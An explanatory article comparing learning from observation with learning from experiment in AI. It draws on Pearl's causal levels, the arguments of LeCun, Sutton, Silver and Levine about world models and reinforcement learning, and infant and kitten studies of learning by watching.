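# Learning from observation and learning from experiment in AI

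## Learning by watching and learning by acting

Observational learning, also called passive learning, is learning from data whose content the learner did not influence, such as recorded video, photographs or text. Experimental learning, also called interactive learning, is learning from the results of actions the learner chose. AI developers use both. A large language model usually learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, then improves its answers by trial and error. Researchers disagree about how much of each a machine needs to understand the physical world. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs, argues that most of this knowledge can come from watching. Richard Sutton and David Silver, who research trial-and-error learning, argue that the learner's own experience is what matters.

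### Seeing and doing

One child watches a light and notices that it comes on whenever someone touches the switch. Another child flips the switch. Both come to expect light after a touch, and in an ordinary house both are right. But suppose the switch is dead, a timer turns the light on at dusk, and the people in the house habitually reach for the switch at that moment. The child who watches sees exactly what it saw before, but the child who flips the switch at noon gets no light.

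In the house with the timer, dusk is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things (the touch and the light) occur together although neither affects the other. The child removed dusk's influence on the touch by choosing to touch the switch at noon, rather than when people habitually did. This was an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine its value.

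In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) uses different notation for the two children's questions. P(y | x) is the probability of y given that we observe x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y given that we intervene to set X to x. In a house with a working switch, the two probabilities match. In the house with the timer, P(light | touch) is close to 1, but P(light | do(touch)) is only the share of the day the light is on anyway.

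Pearl arranges questions on three levels. Association questions are about which things occur together. For example, customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Intervention questions are about what happens if somebody changes something, such as doubling a price. Old sales records can't settle this, since customers react to the new price and earlier price rises happened under other market conditions. Counterfactual questions concern a single past case, such as whether the aspirin stopped my headache. Pearl argues that no amount of information from one level can by itself answer a question from a higher one, and there is a short numerical proof of this for association and intervention. But someone who already knows which common causes are at work can sometimes correct for them and answer a higher-level question from passive data, as Pearl shows in the same paper.

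A table in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) matches kinds of machine learning to the levels of seeing, doing and counterfactuals. It places learning from labelled or unlabelled examples under seeing. It lists the multi-armed bandit under doing. In this problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The entry for counterfactuals is blank.

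Young children, too, can predict an event without acting to bring it about. *Mind the Gap* (Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which a block slid across a stage and touched a base, and a toy plane wired to the base immediately began to spin. Toddlers of about two and preschoolers of nearly four learned the sequence equally well. When the plane stayed still on one trial, almost all of them looked towards it anyway. When asked to make the plane go, almost all the preschoolers pushed the block to the base and looked to the plane. The toddlers pushed the block when prompted, but none of them looked to the plane. They did look if they had earlier watched a person push the block, and they did better if an adult had told them that the block could "make it go". The toddlers who succeeded had also only watched, but what they watched was more informative, so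 the result is not good evidence that children learn better by acting than by watching.

### Predicting, choosing and forecasting

Self-supervised learning is the main way machines learn from passive data. The developer hides part of the data and trains a model to predict it from the rest, so nobody has to label anything. The hidden part may be the next word of a text or the next second of a video. Some video models predict the missing frames themselves. Others, including the joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA) that LeCun favours, predict only a numerical summary of the frames.

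Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to increase a reward signal. A program learning a video game presses buttons, receives points, and gradually becomes more likely to repeat the button presses that led to points. It learns a policy, the rule an agent uses to pick an action in a given situation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy more exactly as a mapping from the agent's task and everything it has observed and done so far to a probability for each possible action.

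A policy outputs an action, whereas a world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop. Zhu distinguishes two kinds of world model by their inputs. An action-unconditioned model predicts the next observation from the past alone, while an action-conditioned model also takes in an action and predicts its result. Suppose both have learned from footage of cars arriving at a junction. The unconditioned model can continue the clip with a left or right turn, in roughly the proportions in which the filmed drivers turned, because, as Zhu puts it, such a model implicitly averages over the behaviour in its data. The action-conditioned model is given the action "steer left" and predicts the view from the left-hand road, so only its forecast is directly useful to a driver.

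Writers disagree about what counts as a world model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) classes the video generator Sora, when used for forecasting, as a passive predictor and GAIA-1, a driving model that takes actions as input, as an action-conditioned one. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, excluding systems that merely generate plausible video. *World Models* (2026) distinguishes world models from other predictors partly by their ability to answer questions such as "What would happen if I turned left instead of right?" LeCun's 2022 position paper allows a world model to predict either the natural course of events or the results of proposed actions, while the slides of his 2026 talk mention only "the consequences of imagined actions and interventions". A claim that video "teaches a world model" may therefore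 be true if the term covers passive prediction but false if it requires predicting the results of actions.

### System A and System B

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) formulates learning from observation (System A) and learning from action (System B) as two mathematical problems. The names resemble the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 and System 2, which are fast and slow ways of reaching an answer, but Systems A and B differ in where the learning comes from.

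System A starts from a body of data D. A task generator G takes an example x from D and splits it into an input and a target, say a sentence with a gap and the missing word. A model f with adjustable parameters θ guesses the target from the input, and a loss L measures how wrong the guess is. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

minimise over θ: E[ L( f(xᵢₙ; θ), xₜₐᵣ ) ], where x ~ D and (xᵢₙ, xₜₐᵣ) = G(x)

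System B starts from a world in some state sₜ at time t. The agent draws an action aₜ from its policy π, receives a reward r, and the world moves to a new state according to its dynamics M. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, in which later rewards count for less:

maximise over π: J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], where aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ) and sₜ₊₁ ~ M(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

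The two formulas differ most in what they average over. In System A, the data D stay the same whatever the model does. In System B, the average runs over states and actions that the policy produces, so changing the policy changes the data. The learner can therefore seek out data it lacks, but it can also get stuck if a poor policy never reaches the situations it would learn from.

Most of the strengths and weaknesses that Dupoux and colleagues list follow from this. System A scales well to large datasets. It finds representations (the lists of numbers into which a model turns an image, a video or a text) that range from simple features to abstract categories and carry over to other tasks. But people have to carefully assemble D and devise G for each new domain, and the formula doesn't include a way to choose what to observe next. It doesn't include actions, so the representations aren't connected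 to anything the agent can do. System A learners also struggle to tell correlation from causation.

System B's learning is tied to control from the start. It can learn from rewards that are rare or come late, and by searching it can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated. Dupoux and colleagues give the example of children, who learn to walk by rolling, crawling and wobbling rather than by first copying the adults around them. But System B often needs many attempts, even for simple tasks, and the difficulty grows with the number of possible actions. A chess player has a limited choice of moves, while a robot or an animated body may have, by their estimate, 200 to 300 degrees of freedom. System B also needs a well-specified reward, which is seldom available outside games.

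Dupoux and colleagues conclude that a learner needs both kinds of learning. System A can give System B compact descriptions of the world and predictions that replace some of the blind trials, and System B can collect better data for System A. At present, engineers fix the order of the two by hand. Dupoux and colleagues propose a controller, System M, that would switch between them, but acknowledge that this is only a blueprint. They are also not firm about what watching can achieve. The main text counts causation among System A's weak points, yet an appendix table lists causal learning as something System A does when joined to slow, step-by-step inference.

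### Degrees of control

Some learners fall between those that only watch and those that experiment, because they act a little. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) lists five ways an agent can gather information about the world.

| Mode | What the learner controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive observation | Nothing | Footage from a fixed street camera |
| Active foveation | Where in the scene it directs its attention | Looking around inside a wide-angle video |
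| Passive agency | Nothing, but another agent acts in the scene | Watching someone cook |
| Active egomotion | The position of its sensors | Flying a camera round a building |
| Active agency | Things in the environment | Pushing a cup across a table |

LeCun thinks a machine could in principle derive the laws of motion from observation alone, but that efficient training may call for the more active modes. The last mode also requires choosing between exploring (trying something new to learn from it) and exploiting what already works. The main open question for him is how much knowledge needs each mode. In the sentence where he poses it, he evidently counts foveation and passive agency as forms of passive observation, although the printed mode numbers are switched.

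Foveation, egomotion and agency differ in how much the learner controls. Passive agency differs from passive observation in whether anyone in the scene is acting, so the list is not quite a single scale.

Being able to control its own sensors helps a learner a good deal, even without intervening on the scene. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes earlier computer vision research on problems such as recovering an object's shape from its shading. These problems are ill-posed for a passive observer, meaning that the data do not fix one answer, but they become well-posed once the observer can steer its sensors. For example, a small ball nearby and a large ball far away can look the same from one spot, but an observer can tell them apart by stepping to the side. A recording from someone else's moving camera carries much of the same information, though the viewer also has to work out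 the camera's path. Neither kind of movement changes the scene, so a child who walks around a lamp can learn its shape but not what its switch does.

Three sources of data on which current AI depends are hard to place.

Video of people acting is passive agency. Unlike most street camera footage, it shows someone intervening, but the learner chooses neither the action nor its timing, so a hidden factor such as dusk could still cause both the action and what follows it. The footage also lacks the commands that moved the person's muscles, and a robot's body differs from a human one. Dupoux and colleagues call translating actions from one body to the other the retargeting problem. Roboticists commonly avoid it through teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot directly, producing actions the robot can repeat.

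The term "observational learning" can mislead because psychologists use it for learning from the behaviour of others, especially by imitation. In statistics and machine learning, a model that learns from footage of waves is an observational learner, even though there is nobody to imitate. A child who copies a dance step starts by watching but then has to practise, which is experimental learning.

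Logs of another robot are offline data, which means that a learner trains on another agent's recorded interactions without acting itself. The logs include the robot's actions, so a policy or an action-conditioned world model can learn from them directly. Developers even run reinforcement learning on such logs, so a system trained with reinforcement learning has not necessarily learned by acting. Zhu describes how the actions of a policy that copies recorded behaviour lead it, once deployed, into situations that the log hardly covers, where its errors compound. Logs can also mislead a model through confounding. Suppose an operator slowed the robot whenever the floor was wet, but the log does not record the wetness. A model could learn from it that slowing down leads to slipping. If the robot had instead picked its speeds at random, the log would be as good as the learner's own experiment,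 at least for the speeds it contains.

Text that reports experiments is the oddest of the three because it is passive data about interventions. A language model that reads the results of a drug trial has not intervened in anything, but the trial was an intervention, so its result is information about P(y | do(x)). Pearl's levels sort information by what it is about, whoever gathered it, so a large library is not purely observational in Pearl's sense even if its reader is. Zhu makes a related point about ordinary text, which is full of actions and their consequences, so a model trained only to predict the next word may pick up something of how the world responds to actions. Zhu adds that such training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long stretches of interaction. If nobody has tried an intervention and written up the result, the reader has to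 extrapolate or somebody has to run the experiment.

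## The argument for learning mostly from observation, and its opponents

LeCun's case for learning mostly by watching rests on three premises.

1. A learner gets far more information per example from predicting its input than from a label or a reward.
2. The senses deliver an enormous amount of input to predict. A child's eyes take in about as many bytes in four years as a large language model reads in training.
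3. Trial and error in the physical world is slow, dangerous and hard to run in parallel.

He concludes that a machine should acquire most of its knowledge by predicting video and other sensor data, and act only as much as it must. Each premise has a good deal of truth. But the points about information and volume are arguments for prediction, and a learner that acts can predict too, so his case depends mostly on the cost of acting.

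### Bits per example

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, compares learning to a cake in which self-supervised learning is the sponge, supervised learning (from examples that people have labelled) is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. The proportions reflect how much each kind of learner has to predict. A reinforcement learner predicts an occasional single number, which amounts to a few bits for some of its examples. A supervised learner predicts a category or a few numbers, which amounts to 10 to 10,000 bits. A self-supervised learner may predict whole frames of a video, which LeCun puts at millions of bits.

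A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a program that learns only whether it won or lost at Go gets at most one bit per game. A label that picks one of 1,000 categories carries log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. Ten greyscale frames of 128 by 128 pixels, at one byte per pixel, contain about 1.3 million bits.

However, 1.3 million bits is the size of the clip, and there may be much less than that to learn from it. Much of a video is fluttering leaves or camera noise, which nobody could predict and few people need to predict. LeCun agrees, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses why predicting every pixel fails. Nobody knows how to compute a useful probability distribution over all possible video frames, so his JEPA models predict only a summary of them. "Millions of bits" is therefore only an upper limit on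 what the models he recommends can learn from the clip.

The cake analogy also compares training signals, not sources of data. A robot that pushes a cup can train by predicting what it will see next, and it gets as many bits from this as it would from someone else's footage. The analogy is a good argument against learning from reward alone, but it is not a reason to prefer watching to acting. Some bits are also more useful than others. In the house with the dead light switch, flipping the switch once at noon provides one bit that years of watching the family at dusk would not.

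### Four years of seeing

In his April 2026 lecture *World Models*, LeCun estimated how much data a child and a language model take in.

- **Child:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 1 byte per second per fibre ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes
- **Language model:** 3 × 10¹³ tokens (words or pieces of words) × 3 bytes per token ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A person reading 250 words a minute for nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read the model's text. LeCun's 2025 slides, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, mistakenly give 450,000 years at twelve hours a day instead of about 300,000, but the byte counts are the same.

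LeCun concludes that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model. His inputs are all round numbers, so the margin is too small to support that claim. If each fibre carried half a byte per second, the language model would have seen more. His estimate supports only the weaker claim that the two volumes are of similar size, although the child needed four years and a person would need longer than modern humans have existed to read the text.

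The usual objection is that video is highly redundant. One frame looks much like the next, so the raw byte count overstates how much information the child received. Sergey Levine, a professor at Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, makes a similar point about robot recordings in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. He says the recordings are enormous in bytes but probably low in information, because successive time steps are so correlated. If 99% of the child's stream were predictable from the rest, the remainder would be about an eightieth of the language model's text. Text is redundant too, though less so.

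LeCun replies that self-supervised learning exploits redundancy. His 2022 slides define the method as capturing dependencies between inputs, and inputs that depend on one another are redundant by definition. If every pixel were independent of the others, the data would have the most information possible, but a learner could not predict any pixel from the others.

I think this is right as far as it goes, but there are different kinds of redundancy.

 

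A model can predict most of a video frame by copying the previous one, which teaches it nothing about objects. Predicting that a ball rolling behind a sofa will come out the other side requires some understanding of how balls behave. Both predictions exploit redundancy in the video, but a model trained with a method that rewards copying may never learn to make the second kind.

Results from video models also give reason to doubt that volume matters much. V-JEPA 2, one of the models in LeCun's lecture, learned from a million hours of unlabelled video, as many hours as 62 children spend awake, in total, by the age of four. Yet he complains in the same lecture that no robot can clear a dinner table. So either the models learn from video in the wrong way, or a child gets something that video lacks. Children, after all, choose where to look and what to pick up, and the byte count leaves this out.

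### The cost of trying

Reinforcement learning needs what LeCun calls "insane amounts of trials". This matters little in a simulated game, where a developer can run thousands of copies of a program faster than real time. A physical robot can't run faster than real time, every extra copy costs money, and mistakes break things. In an older interview with the AI company Imbue, Levine said that a robot left to learn dishwashing from scratch at home would probably wave its arm around, break the window and the dishes, and then break itself.

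LeCun's favourite example is learning to drive. A 17-year-old learns in about 20 hours of practice, but nobody has yet built a car that drives itself everywhere and in all conditions. He attributes the difference to the model of the world that the teenager already has at the first lesson.

The comparison is good evidence that prior knowledge saves trials, but poor evidence about where that knowledge came from. At the child's rate of 4,000 waking hours a year, a 17-year-old has been awake for about 68,000 hours and has spent many of them walking, cycling and catching balls. A fair test would need a learner who had watched for 17 years and hardly moved.

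Mistakes also do much more harm in some tasks than in others. Levine points out to Patel that nobody would let a teenager learn to drive alone, but that many parents would let a child try the dishes. A robot that folds a T-shirt badly can see the mistake, correct it, and avoid it next time. If the robot is already doing useful work, that work helps pay for the data. Levine hopes to reach this point with a narrow range of tasks and then widen the range. He had not reached it in September 2025, when he estimated that the company's robot data was one to two orders of magnitude smaller than the datasets used to train models on images and text. Learning by experiment was still expensive for robots then, as the argument for observation assumes, but the price could fall.

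### What LeCun holds now

In November 2025, LeCun told Meta that he was leaving after 12 years as its chief AI scientist, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His new company, AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

In the April lecture, LeCun said that AMI Labs was building self-supervised models of any kind of data, such as video, sensor readings and scientific measurements, as well as agents that plan with those models. The agents are supposed to have lasting memory, plan at several levels of detail, and handle new tasks without being trained for them. Many of the intended uses are industrial. A modern jet engine, for example, has more than 1,000 sensors, and he expects his models to learn from such data how the whole system responds to interventions.

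LeCun doesn't think that watching is enough. The world models in his lecture have to predict the results of actions, so one that has learned only from footage is unfinished. V-JEPA 2 was accordingly trained in two phases, first on video with parts hidden and then on data that included actions. LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, in which an agent tries out sequences of actions in its world model, carries out the start of the best one, and then plans again. He would still use reinforcement learning when the outcome differs from the prediction, to correct the world model or the critic, the component that estimates how well a situation will turn out.

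LeCun also thinks an agent should be curious. In the conversation with Manyika, he says that it should take actions whose results it can't predict with confidence, as babies do when they drop toys from a highchair to watch them fall. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a related method by Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues that lets a world model respond to surprises while it is planning, such as an object that weighs less than expected. LeCun's view is therefore that a system should first learn from a great deal of observation and then from a little action.

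His claim that language models are a dead end is a separate one. He grants that they are useful, and that AI can write code and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he tells anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on them. One of his arguments, in the 2025 slides, is a formula. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

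P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 3,000 tokens would be right about 5% of the time. Success at the Olympiad is hard to reconcile with this estimate, since the proofs are long. The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent, because a model that notices a mistake can go back and fix it. LeCun could answer that the successful systems are no longer pure language models, since some of them generate many candidates and pick the best. This is a fair point about architecture, but it greatly narrows his claim that language models are a dead end.

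His other arguments concern the physical world. Language has a finite list of possible next words, but video has no such list of possible next frames, so a method that works for text may not work for video. In September 2026 he was still telling computer vision researchers that predicting pixels is a false problem, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026). In October he and Randall Balestriero published a study in which a small model trained on good data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, as Cadot (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*. The study addresses whether size can make up for the wrong data, but not whether the right data must come from acting.

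Either of LeCun's claims could be true without the other. Video could teach a machine physics even if language models kept improving without limit. Progress could also stall with both video and language models, which is closer to what Sutton expects.

### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have used up most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. Human data also lacks the theorems and technologies that people have yet to discover. They conclude that progress needs data that gets better as the learner does. The learner's own experience meets this need, but a fixed method of generating artificial data does not, because a strong learner soon outgrows it.

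Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human one, whereas in LeCun's cake analogy most learning comes from observation and very little from trial and error.

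Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from what happens in the world. Developers often train language models on the judgement of people who rate an answer without seeing what would happen if somebody followed it. A model trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would instead have a health assistant learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. People can still provide the signal if they report a consequence, such as how a cake tasted, rather than judge the recipe by reading it.

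They add that a model that learned only from human thought would inherit the errors of its time. One trained 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People escaped such errors by forming hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. They still see a use for world models, and propose that an agent should learn one from its own stream of experience, use it to plan, and keep correcting it.

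Much of this argument concerns human data, meaning text that people wrote and answers that people rated. A model that learns from a recording of a river isn't confined to what people have believed about rivers, so the point about inherited errors hardly applies to LeCun's proposal. The point about a fixed dataset does apply, because footage doesn't change according to what the model still needs to learn.

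AlphaProof is also a favourable case, because its world is a proof checker that is fast, takes little compute and is never wrong, and failed attempts do no damage. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not carry over from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended reality, but they argue that the world is full of measurable signals. Some of those signals are very slow. They suggest that a science agent could learn from carbon dioxide levels, but these change over years and for many reasons, so the effect of one agent's advice would be almost impossible to isolate. LeCun's complaint that rewards provide only a few bits once in a while applies fully here.

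Sutton has since put more weight on the "big world hypothesis", which he and his former student Khurram Javed set out in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, partly because it contains many other agents, so everything an agent knows is a rough approximation. An agent can keep its approximation good only for the part of the world it is in, and to do that it must keep learning. Sutton considers it absurd to expect expertise from a language model whose weights never change after training.

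Javed also calls synthetic data a big mistake, since a small program can only generate a small world. The interviewer objected that some newer self-driving companies train their cars mostly in simulation, apparently with success. Javed answered that teams of engineers had to build the simulator, find where it departed from reality, and fix it. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators and fix them as they go. This is close to LeCun's world model with corrections, except that in Javed's version the model comes from the agent's own experience from the start.

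Sutton's point that the internet is finite is stronger for text than for video. LeCun estimates that people upload as many hours of video to YouTube in 30 minutes as a child is awake in four years. The big world hypothesis is an argument against any model that stops learning, whatever it learned from. It has less bearing on how a model should begin, and there Sutton's view is more moderate than his reputation suggests. He says that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and expects people to copy trained robots rather than train each one from scratch. Copying would also reduce the experience each robot needs, since all of them could learn from one robot's mistakes, such as breaking dishes.

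Investors have backed both camps. Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to build a machine that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is worth $5 billion and hopes to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

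### Why video has lagged behind text

Models have so far learned less about the physical world from predicting video than the success of language models would lead one to expect. LeCun worked on video prediction for at least ten years before language models took off, and he told Manyika that learning from video has turned out to be much harder than learning from text. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2026) also notes that the success of language models has not carried over as well to vision, and tests whether training on video can narrow the gap.

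Levine offers an explanation in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, published in June 2025 in his newsletter, *Learning and Control*. He compares text to the shadows that the prisoners see on the wall of Plato's cave. In his view, text is a shadow of human thought, and a model that learns to predict it gets something like an indirect scan of human brains. People had already explored the world and worked out what was worth writing down, and a video model doesn't have that help. If he is right, the success of language models is weak evidence for learning by watching, because the text they learn from was written by people who had acted in the world.

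He gave Patel the example of a camera pointed out of a window, which records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A model could spend all its capacity on the physics of clouds and never learn about the pedestrians. In text, people have already picked out what matters to them.

LeCun and Levine agree that a model must ignore most of what a camera records, but they disagree about how to choose what to ignore. LeCun's models keep what they can predict. Levine thinks the choice should depend on a purpose, which a robot has because it is trying to do a job. The two criteria can give different results. A cloud's slow drift is easy to predict but useless to a driver, and a pedestrian's next step may be the most important thing in the scene even though it is hard to predict. In Levine's comparison, two people spend a year watching the same recordings of sport, and the one who knows from the start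 that they will have to play tennis learns more.

Levine's essay *Sporks of AGI* (2025) argues that the substitutes roboticists use when real robot data is too expensive, such as simulations, videos of people, and recordings from hand-held grippers, can supplement real data but can't replace it. The title compares these substitutes to a spork, which is a poor spoon and a poor fork. Levine says a substitute helps only where it overlaps with what the robot will face, and that this overlap shrinks as models become more capable, because they get better at distinguishing the substitute from real conditions. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but this also removes information it needs to generalise.

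One reader objected that this is close to a tautology, because the best training data is obviously the real thing. The reader thought it more useful to ask how much of it a robot needs, since tennis players build most of their skill in drills. Levine replied that, of the people who had called the essay obvious, about half thought it obviously right and the other half obviously wrong. He did not say how much real data a robot needs. His own robots suggest that not all of the training data has to be the real thing, since Physical Intelligence builds its models on an open Google model that has already learned from text and images. In May 2026 he was still saying on the podcast Automated that progress depends on collecting the right real-world data and on improving through use.

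### What each side needs

For LeCun to be right:

- A model that learns by predicting video has to keep the details that later tasks depend on, although no task has told it which they are.
- A small amount of data with actions has to be enough to turn a model of what happens into a model of what the agent can do.
- Causes that footage leaves ambiguous have to be few, or cheap to settle by experiment.
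- The finished model has to fail rarely enough that occasional correction keeps it accurate.

For Silver and Sutton to be right:

- Experience in the physical world has to become nearly as affordable as experience with a proof checker, whether through cheaper robots, copying, or simulators that agents learn for themselves.
- Signals that an agent can measure have to track what people want, and respond to its actions soon enough to learn from.
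- Passive data of every kind, including video, has to run out of useful lessons well before machines are as capable as people want them to be.
- An agent has to be able to go on learning without losing what it already knows, a problem that Sutton regards as curable.

For Levine to be right:

- A robot with a job to do has to learn more from the same video than a model that only watches.
- Robots have to become useful early enough that their work pays for their data.
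- Simulations and videos of people have to lose value, relative to real robot data, as models grow.

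## What infants and animals learn by watching

LeCun traces the teenage driver's knowledge of the world back to infancy. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that babies learn it "mostly by observation, because they can hardly act in the world".

A baby could know something without having handled anything for three reasons. The knowledge could be innate, developing without any particular experience. The baby could have absorbed it from whatever it happened to see. Or the baby could have sought it out, by following a moving toy or staring at whatever surprised it. Only the second resembles training a model on recorded video, but "observation" covers all three.

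### Looking longer at the impossible

Babies younger than about nine months don't lift a cloth after seeing somebody cover a toy with it. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that for these babies the toy no longer exists. But lifting a cloth to get a toy means doing one thing in order to do another, which babies also can't manage until about nine months, so a baby could fail to search while knowing exactly where the toy was.

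Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, devised a test that doesn't require babies to use their hands. They showed 21 babies, five months and 12 days old on average, a wooden screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge, until the babies lost interest. Then they put a yellow box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, a one-way mirror made the screen seem to swing through the box for the full 180 degrees. The babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had just grown bored with that movement. If they had forgotten the box, they should have preferred the shorter swing, which was new to them. The preference disappeared when the box stood to one side, out of the screen's way. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object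 Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, used a similar test with younger babies.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, doubted that the babies were thinking about the box. They habituated each of 36 infants to one of three screen movements, tested all of them on the same four events, and concluded that looking times depended on how new or familiar each event was. A baby who isn't yet bored with the full swing may still prefer it because it is familiar. This could explain the original preference, but it doesn't easily explain why the preference disappeared when the box stood to one side, since the full swing was just as familiar then.

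The case for early knowledge no longer depends on the drawbridge experiment. Baillargeon's *Infants' Physical World* (2004) describes infants of two and a half months, the youngest tested, who looked longer when a toy mouse vanished behind one screen and came out from behind another without crossing the gap. They also noticed when a container slid away and left behind an object that should have been trapped inside it. LeCun estimates that a baby that age has been awake for at most about 800 hours. Baillargeon doubts that such young babies have seen enough of these events to learn each outcome separately. She thinks they apply general principles, probably innate, that objects exist continuously and that two solid things can't occupy the same space.

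Other expectations take longer. *Origins of knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992) found that young infants' reasoning respects continuity and solidity but not gravity or inertia. *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) found that infants at six and ten months expect a hidden moving object to follow a connected, unobstructed path. In *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion* (Kim and Spelke, 1992), seven-month-olds looked longer when a ball sped up or slowed down wrongly on a slope, but five-month-olds didn't. Expectations about support also develop gradually. At about three months, infants expect a box to fall if nothing is under it, but it takes until about six and a half months for them to expect it to fall when only a sliver of its base rests on a platform. Babies see things fall all day, so if they learned simply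 from how often they saw a regularity, it would be odd for gravity to lag so far behind solidity.

The best evidence that infants do learn physics after birth is how piecemeal their knowledge is. They work out that a short screen can't hide a tall object, and then have to discover the same thing again for containers and for covers. Baillargeon gives these approximate ages:

| What the infant takes into account | Object behind a screen | Object in a container | Object under a cover |
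|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 3.5 months | 7.5 months | 12 months |
| Transparency | 7.5 months | 10 months | not given |

These ages don't show whether infants learned by watching, since babies begin to reach for things at four to six months and may learn about containers by putting toys in cups. But Baillargeon and Su-hua Wang taught infants the rule about covers at nine and a half months by demonstration alone. An experimenter showed that a cover was hollow, stood it next to a tall object, and lowered it over the object. A tall cover hid the object completely and a short one left part of it showing. After three such pairs, the infants looked longer when a short cover seemed to hide a tall object completely, and so did another group tested a day later. When false bottoms made all the covers equally shallow, so that the outcomes no longer made sense, the infants did not learn the rule.

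The infants learned very quickly by watching, but they were watching an experiment that somebody else had designed, with the contrast set up and the irrelevant differences removed. Ordinary footage rarely has such controls. The infants also had to explain the outcomes to learn from them, and by Baillargeon's account they did so with the principles they already had.

The clearest success of passive exposure is in speech. Dupoux and colleagues cite research showing that newborns can tell apart speech sounds from many languages. Between six and 12 months, they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing those of others. Babies can also tell individual monkey faces apart at six months but not at nine. Babies neither inherit their language nor choose it, so these changes in speech perception must come from what they hear. But learning which differences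 matter is very different from learning what would happen if they pushed something.

### The kitten carousel

In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published the classic experiment on seeing without acting. They raised kittens in the dark, then put them in pairs into a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and a mechanical linkage used its movements to carry the other round in a basket, so that both saw much the same thing.

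Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. The active kittens avoided the apparent drop, but the passive kittens showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. The passive kittens also did not put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, or blink at an approaching object. After 48 hours of freedom in a lit room, they behaved normally.

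A 1970 follow-up by Hein and colleagues found that riding passively first did not give kittens a head start. Kittens that rode first and then took the active role needed more hours to learn to stretch out their paws than kittens that had been active throughout. This counts against the idea that the passive kittens recovered quickly because they had learned nearly everything from the ride and needed only a little movement to connect it to their legs. That explanation would have supported LeCun's view, since V-JEPA 2 also needed only a little data with actions.

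The 1970 experiments also tested whether passive kittens were simply listless. Each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it was a passenger. It passed the tests when using the first eye and failed them when using the second.

Other laboratories had trouble repeating the carousel result. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the passive kittens had stopped paying attention. They let some kittens watch toy cars race round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups could tell the deep side from the shallow side without having walked. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention could not.

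Held's experiments on people ran into similar difficulties. Adults who wore prisms that shifted their view to one side learned to correct for the shift if they walked, but not if somebody pushed them in a wheelchair, or even if they steered it themselves. Several laboratories then found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found that people adapted without moving. One explanation is that, to adapt, people only need to notice that they see their hand in one place and feel it in another, whoever moved it.

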